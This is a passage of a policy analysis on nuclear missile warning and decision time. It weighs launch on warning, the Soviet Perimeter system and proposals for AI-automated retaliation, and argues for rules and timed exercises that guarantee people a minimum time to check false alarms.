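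The simplest argument for deciding before impact is that missiles destroyed in their silos cannot retaliate. Falcone and colleagues reply that hundreds would probably survive, a more optimistic reading of the research than Lowther and Williams's summary, which gives 100 to 200. They add that Russia would have emptied many of its own silos, so the United States would have more warheads per remaining target than before the attack.

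That reply depends on the size of the attack. Lowther and Williams accept that Russia, with its 2023 forces, would have needed more than all its land-based missiles to destroy the American ones. They expected Russia to exceed the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting both arsenals, before any attack. The treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China all seek to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. Estimates of how many silos would survive may therefore be too high if they assume the old limits. But extra warheads would do little against a submarine whose position the attacker does not know.

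The possible loss of command is harder to address. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Prompt launch is a poor remedy, because a missile from a nearby submarine could kill the president before the first briefing ended. Winnefeld's delayed order has the same problem, because someone must still give it before the leadership is lost. Protected communications and successors in separate places would help under any posture, and Chambers and colleagues also recommend making command systems more survivable.

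Lowther and Williams see deterrence as the main purpose of prompt launch, because President Putin cannot know whether he would be striking empty silos. Chambers and colleagues similarly worry about the signal that abandoning the option would send to adversaries and allies. Winnefeld answers that a delayed response also deters, provided the adversary knows about it. None of these effects helps in a false alarm, because there is no attacker to deter. Since prompt launch is useful for deterring a deliberate attack but harmful when a warning is wrong, people who disagree about whether an attack or a false warning is more likely will also disagree about the policy.

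Lowther and Williams consider a mistaken launch very unlikely because the system has many layers of safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They point out that no past accident or false alarm has led to war. Falcone and colleagues use the same image to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the pressure to launch in time makes people trust the warning, so weaknesses in the sensors, the software and the decision can line up.

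Chambers and colleagues would rather help a president use the available minutes well. They suggest a crisis handbook, exercises for senior advisers, reliable conference links, non-nuclear options and earlier detection of an enemy's preparations. These measures would cost little compared with rebuilding the arsenal, and most would be useful whether or not prompt launch remained an option.

None of the three largest nuclear powers appears to be moving towards a posture that would let it wait until after impact to decide. The United States keeps the option to launch under attack, though the State Department denies that it has a launch-on-warning doctrine. Russia appears to have a similar option, according to the National Security Archive's reading of Putin's remarks. China long planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, but in 2026 Richter and Tom described it as developing an "early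 warning counterstrike" posture, which would give Chinese leaders a deadline much like the one American leaders face. Governments reveal little about how many weapons they keep on alert, so changes may be under way that outsiders cannot see.

### Automatic retaliation

One way to deal with a short decision window is to let a machine respond. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

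Other accounts describe Perimeter as more automated. Lowther and McGiffin quote a description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once leaders had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who has said that the system works and has been improved.

A satellite error like the one Petrov faced could not by itself have triggered Perimeter, because the system required an actual explosion. Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. In this respect it resembled Winnefeld's plan more than launch on warning, although Winnefeld stresses that under his plan a president makes the decision.

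In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin suggested a system in which a president would choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this system, unlike Perimeter, would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons would leave too little time for anything else, and cited an estimate of six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile. They also wrote that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and that they mainly wanted the problem of shrinking decision time to be taken seriously.

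Lowther and McGiffin's follow-up five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, is more specific. In manual mode, the system would show the president the response that best fitted choices made in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary. They rightly note that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face a first real alarm without any practice.

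But choosing responses in advance only settles what to do if an attack comes. Nobody can tell whether a particular alarm is real until it occurs, and in automatic mode people are deliberately given no time to judge it. Lowther and McGiffin would use several algorithms of different types and call in a person if the results differed. Algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same error. The president would also be most likely to choose automatic mode in a crisis, when exercises, sabotage and unusual troop movements make misleading data more common.

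Nuclear command already uses automation. Horowitz and colleagues list rapid missile retargeting and rockets that can transmit launch codes to silos. These functions carry out a decision that a person has made.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make nuclear threats more credible. Their theory comes from the game of chicken, in which a driver who throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In survey experiments, British members of parliament and two samples of the public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. The scenarios varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. There was some evidence in all three samples that automating the threat made it even more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

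The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Members of the public shown an automated threat wanted more military spending than those shown a vague one. They also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, whereas the members of parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz warn against building such systems but conclude that governments may have an incentive to do so. The participants were reading about an imaginary crisis, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave in a real one.

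Nathan Orlando, writing in IISS's *Survival* (2026), stresses that human judgement is crucial to averting the use of nuclear weapons. In Petrov's case, software that accepted the Soviet computer's false report would have matched it to a planned response for a small attack, whereas Petrov could doubt the satellite system itself. Human judgement may fail too, but it is valuable as a separate check, just as a second sensor would be.

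An article in War on the Rocks also warns of hacking and cites the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which automated flight software played a part. It adds that machine learning would be harder to understand than the fixed rules of a system like Perimeter.

Some specialists doubt that any leader would want such a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that proposing one would end a democratic politician's career, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to hand over important decisions. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* agrees that fully autonomous launch is unlikely, but cites the Soviet Perimeter system as a counterexample. Soviet leaders accepted some automation because they feared losing command altogether, and another government with the same fear might do the same.

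### What a saved minute is worth

Lin argues that assessing the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command requires considering a country's nuclear posture. AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, or it might produce more false signs of attack. The harm from a false sign depends on whether the country has weapons it feels it must fire at once. A country without silo-based missiles would have less reason to act on a warning before impact. Lin uses this only as an illustration and takes no position on whether to scrap the missiles.

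The earlier model of unresolved alarms can roughly quantify his principle. The example again has ten alarms a year, and crews resolve 90% of them in one minute on average and the other 10% in 11 minutes. The table shows how much one extra minute helps.

| Decision window | Unresolved alarms a year | One extra minute prevents one unresolved alarm about every |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.2 | 3 years |
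| 10 minutes | 0.40 | 28 years |
| 60 minutes | 0.004 | 2,700 years |

On these assumptions, an extra minute would resolve about 95 times as many additional alarms with a ten-minute window as with an hour. It would resolve none if it still left no time for human judgement, as with some missile flights between India and Pakistan. In the ten-minute case, changing the posture to give leaders an hour would remove 99% of unresolved alarms, while software that saved one minute would remove about 9%.

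Countries with little time to decide before impact have the most to gain from faster software, but they also have the least time to notice its mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be more likely to take dangerous risks with AI.

AI could also create such doubts. If American software saved the president one minute but Russian software made American submarines easy to find, the president could lose hours of potential decision time.

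## Writing human time into rules and tests

A government can change its rules for warning crews much faster than it can rebuild its nuclear arsenal, which takes decades. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) enters their command systems. None of these promises appears to set a minimum time for human judgement.

### What governments have promised

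The Biden administration made the most detailed promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It committed to keeping a person "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. A missile warning informs such a decision, so the wording could cover early warning. But Lin points out that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing warning data.

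The pledge's history suggests that it was aimed mainly at the launch decision. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he proposed a pledge in 2021 and that Pentagon staff found the idea strange. He thinks it got into the review because they had "bigger fish to fry". He wanted the president to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. The pledge allows AI to be used for early warning as long as a person takes part in assessing the warning.

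The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or renewed the pledge. Strategic Command assured Congress in 2025 that human judgement would remain the final authority, but this covers little of what happens before the final decision. In a June interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. They added that much work remained on the commitment to human control.

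Congress has put a narrower principle into law. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. This requirement protects the steps after the decision, which the warning has already influenced. The House passed its bill for 2027 in July 2026, but the Senate had not begun debating it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Defense Department but mentions no rule on nuclear warning. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add broader safeguards to the act.

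Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. A prime minister who gave the order personally would satisfy that wording even if no person had examined the warning. A joint paper by Britain, France and the United States in the same year, like the American review, also covered actions critical to "informing" a decision.

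The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting. He considers it a success but "wouldn't call it an agreement".

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the broadest wording of these texts. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. If those systems include warning, as they do under the American definition, the demand covers warning crews as well as the president. The Assembly also expressed concern in the preamble about "shortened action and response windows", which is the closest any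 of these texts comes to addressing time. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice, but did not suggest how long a person should have.

According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, the resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opponents, although the resolution quotes the British and French promise with approval. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime". Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry,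 uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The resolution does not bind the countries that would have to apply it, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 covers the companies' internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It does not appear to affect military warning crews.

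The US-China summit that month was slightly more relevant. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue had begun by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A standard for how much time people have for checking would fit that description, but there is no public sign that either government has proposed one.

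After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders did make a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

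| Promise | Covers early warning? | Covers the launch decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Possibly, through "informing" | Yes |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Not explicitly | Yes |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Possibly, through "informing" | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | Only how people carry it out |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes, if command systems include warning | Yes |
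| Trump and Xi, November 2026, unwritten | No | Probably, as a "major military operation" |

Lin describes a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. He argues that this would technically keep a human in the loop, although the leader would know only what the machine had reported. The chain would satisfy the British strategy and the Biden-Xi sentence. It would arguably breach the American pledge, because nobody would take part in informing the president. But even a strict reading of that pledge would allow a crew to approve the machine's answer in five seconds.

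### What a time requirement could contain

A time requirement would need a minimum for H, the human time left for checking and deliberation. One way to set it is to start from how long crews take to reject false alarms. In the earlier invented example, crews resolve 90% of alarms in an average of one minute and the other 10% in an average of 11 minutes. They would need almost eight minutes to resolve 95% of all alarms and about 25 minutes to resolve 99%.

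In Blair's timetable for a Russian missile attack, H is eight minutes. If the example were accurate, meeting a 95% standard would take all eight and leave the president no time to deliberate. Meeting a 99% standard would take longer than the whole 16-minute window. The requirement should therefore set separate minimums for checking and deliberation, so that time for one is not spent on the other. Some checking can happen while officers connect the president, but those minutes should count only for people who can see the data.

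Different threats need different rules. According to the estimates, there would be no time for human judgement before impact if a missile came from a nearby submarine or was fired between India and Pakistan. No minimum above zero could be met in these cases, so the requirement has to state what officers may do without that time. It could allow them to move leaders to safety or disperse bombers, but rule out a nuclear launch on warning alone. A government that set a minimum without this condition would already expect to break it.

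A limit on alerts per operator would protect the time for each check. Suppose a careful check takes 90 seconds on average, so one operator could in theory complete 40 an hour. Alerts do not arrive evenly, and some checks take much longer than others. A standard queueing model with random arrivals and checking times gives these average waits before a check begins:

| Alerts per operator per hour | Share of time spent checking | Average wait |
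|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

A command that set the limit near 40 would make its staff look efficient but leave new alerts waiting for most of a missile's flight. When alerts exceeded a lower limit, the command could call in more staff, pass tracks to another site or have software put the urgent alerts first. It should not respond by shortening the check on an alarm that might lead to a nuclear conference.

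The requirement also has to specify who gets the time that software saves. A sensible default would be to keep the reporting deadline unchanged. If software saves 55 seconds of processing and crews must still report by minute four, they gain 55 seconds to examine the data, though they could still report a clear case earlier. Before moving the deadline to minute three, a commander would have to show that crews still rejected as many false alarms, and someone outside the office that bought the software should approve the change.

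In some emergencies, a commander will need to suspend some of these rules. The waiver in the two-action rule for regional warning is loose, since a site commander may drop the second action at any time during a crisis or war. A better waiver would expire automatically, leave a record for later review, and require a trigger that others can verify, such as the number of alerts waiting. For an alarm that could lead to a nuclear launch, commanders might waive the limit on alerts but never the minimum time for checking, because a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis.

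Lin proposes more general conditions that make AI less risky in a nuclear setting, including adequate time for people to review its output. The others are low stakes, similar commercial uses, a clear way to tell whether the output was right, the ability to separate the AI from the rest of the system, and a way to limit the damage if the AI fails. Software that classifies missile launches meets only some of these conditions. Crews can usually find out afterwards what an ordinary launch was, and engineers can keep the software separate. But the stakes are extremely high, and nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear launch. Whether crews have adequate time depends partly on the rules, so a command could improve this condition without better technology.

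### Measuring the time

The ten measures in SI 534-16 for evaluating regional warning are a starting point for tests. The office that applies them also advises units on how to improve. The released copy omits the measures, so the table gives only what Hayes infers about some of them. The actual list may differ.

| Measure that Hayes infers | Possible use in a time requirement |
|---|---|
| From receiving sensor data to receiving the report, compared with predicted impact | Processing and communication time |
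| Delay before a message reaches everyone | Communication time |
| Time left before impact when the warning arrives | Upper limit on the time to respond |
| Time until a second type of sensor confirms the event | Time left to decide on confirmed data |
| From a change in the missile's track or type to an updated message | Speed of corrections |

Nothing on Hayes's list measures how long a crew takes to reject a false alarm. A unit could do well on all five by passing every alarm upwards immediately. The evaluation therefore needs to record the share of false alarms that crews reject before the deadline, the time each rejection takes, and the share of real attacks that they reject by mistake.

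A command could collect these figures in exercises with planted false alarms. Crews would know they were in an exercise but not which tracks were false, and some tracks would represent real attacks so that crews could not do well by rejecting everything. Each crew would work through comparable events with and without the AI system, in random order. The exercise would have to run on computers with no connection to the live warning display, to avoid repeating the accident of 1979.

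The clock should keep running until the correction has reached everyone who received the alarm. This may take a while, because SI 534-16 has the crew poll the participants in a voice conference during a regional launch, say "Nothing Heard" for anyone who fails to answer, and move on to the next. Crews should expect some participants not to answer in a real event, so a realistic exercise would leave some people off the call. It would also cut some data lines to force crews to report by voice.

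Evaluators also need to count the alarms that nobody resolves. If a crew rejects eight false alarms in two minutes each and has not resolved two others by the deadline, its average rejection time is two minutes only because the average leaves out the two unresolved alarms.

Invented results show how an AI system could look like an improvement and still make the most dangerous errors harder to catch:

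| Invented results | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first assessment | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Real attacks rejected by mistake | 2% | 1% |
| False alarms rejected in time when the software is right | 94% | 98% |
| False alarms rejected in time when the software is wrong | 90% | 80% |

For the crews without AI, evaluators would run the software in the background and hide its answer. The system does better on the first three measures, so a buyer who looked only at averages would probably approve it. But the last row is the most important, because once a filter is in service, it removes most of the false alarms it recognises, and those that still reach a senior officer will mostly be ones it failed to recognise.

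The command would need about 200 such alarms with the AI and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at the usual standard of significance. Twenty crews could each judge ten alarms with the AI and ten without it. In practice the command would need more alarms, because answers from the same crew tend to be similar. It would also have to spread the planted errors over many months, among many correct answers. In the laboratory, people who had just seen an AI fail were much less likely to follow it, so a crew that saw ten failures in one afternoon would be unusually alert.

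Developers update software often, and a result for one version may not hold for the next, so the command would need to repeat at least part of the test after each significant update. Exercises without the president would also not test the time for deliberation, however well they measured the crews.

### Fail-safe reviews

An exercise tests one crew and one system, but AI can also affect a warning through intelligence reports, cyber operations or targeting software. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), calls for every nuclear-armed state to examine these connections through fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

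Williams considers a promise to keep a human in the loop insufficient. She asks how meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI left them so little time to decide that they had to rely on it to keep up. She also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review could bring the two groups together.

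She warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that engineers can adequately test a technology before it enters service. Timed exercises have a similar problem, since planners can only plant the kinds of false alarm they have thought of. But an exercise can still show whether people notice when the software is wrong, even if it doesn't prove that the software is reliable. People who can do this are also better prepared for unexpected errors.

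A review would be more useful if it had to report numbers. Reviewers could ask for H before and after each new system, the share of planted false alarms that crews rejected in time, and every time a commander waived a rule. Governments have usually already said that people remain in control, and without these figures they could complete a review and just say so again. Williams does not propose a minimum time.

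### Can anyone verify a limit?

Lin concludes that nations should not count on mutual agreements to forgo AI in their nuclear forces. During the Cold War, satellites could observe missile silos, submarine construction and missile tests, but they cannot see what software a command centre uses. Inspectors inside the building would not help much, because they would have to examine the code actually running on the computers, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. A country that joined an agreement might also give up valuable capabilities while its rival secretly kept them.

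Lin's argument is convincing against an agreement not to use AI to find submarines, since a country that obeyed it while its rival cheated could lose its ability to retaliate. It is less convincing against a minimum time for checking alarms. If the United States gives its crews longer to reject a false alarm, it is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not Russia does the same. Lin also recommends that countries limit their own uses of AI, and a time requirement could be one of those limits.

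War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) suggests judging the US-China dialogue by a different standard from arms control. The dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, but voluntary measures can still make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Hayes notes that many of the terms in SI 534-16 are unique to Strategic Command and unknown to its adversaries, and he would start by having nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures. A Russian or Chinese officer could then learn what an American crew means by a "false report" without seeing any code.

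The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports more specific proposals from two experts in a long-running US-China dialogue. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. A definition that included time to examine the evidence would be harder to satisfy with a quick click. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems.

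The new incident channel could also be used to report a serious false alarm. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson says any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The analyst Paul Triolo adds that the governments would first have to agree on a threshold for reporting. The threshold could be any AI-related false alarm that led to a threat conference, but each government would be reluctant to reveal a weakness in its warning system.

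Publishing a minimum time has a similar drawback, because an adversary could plan an attack around it. A government worried about this could publish its test method but keep the number of minutes secret.
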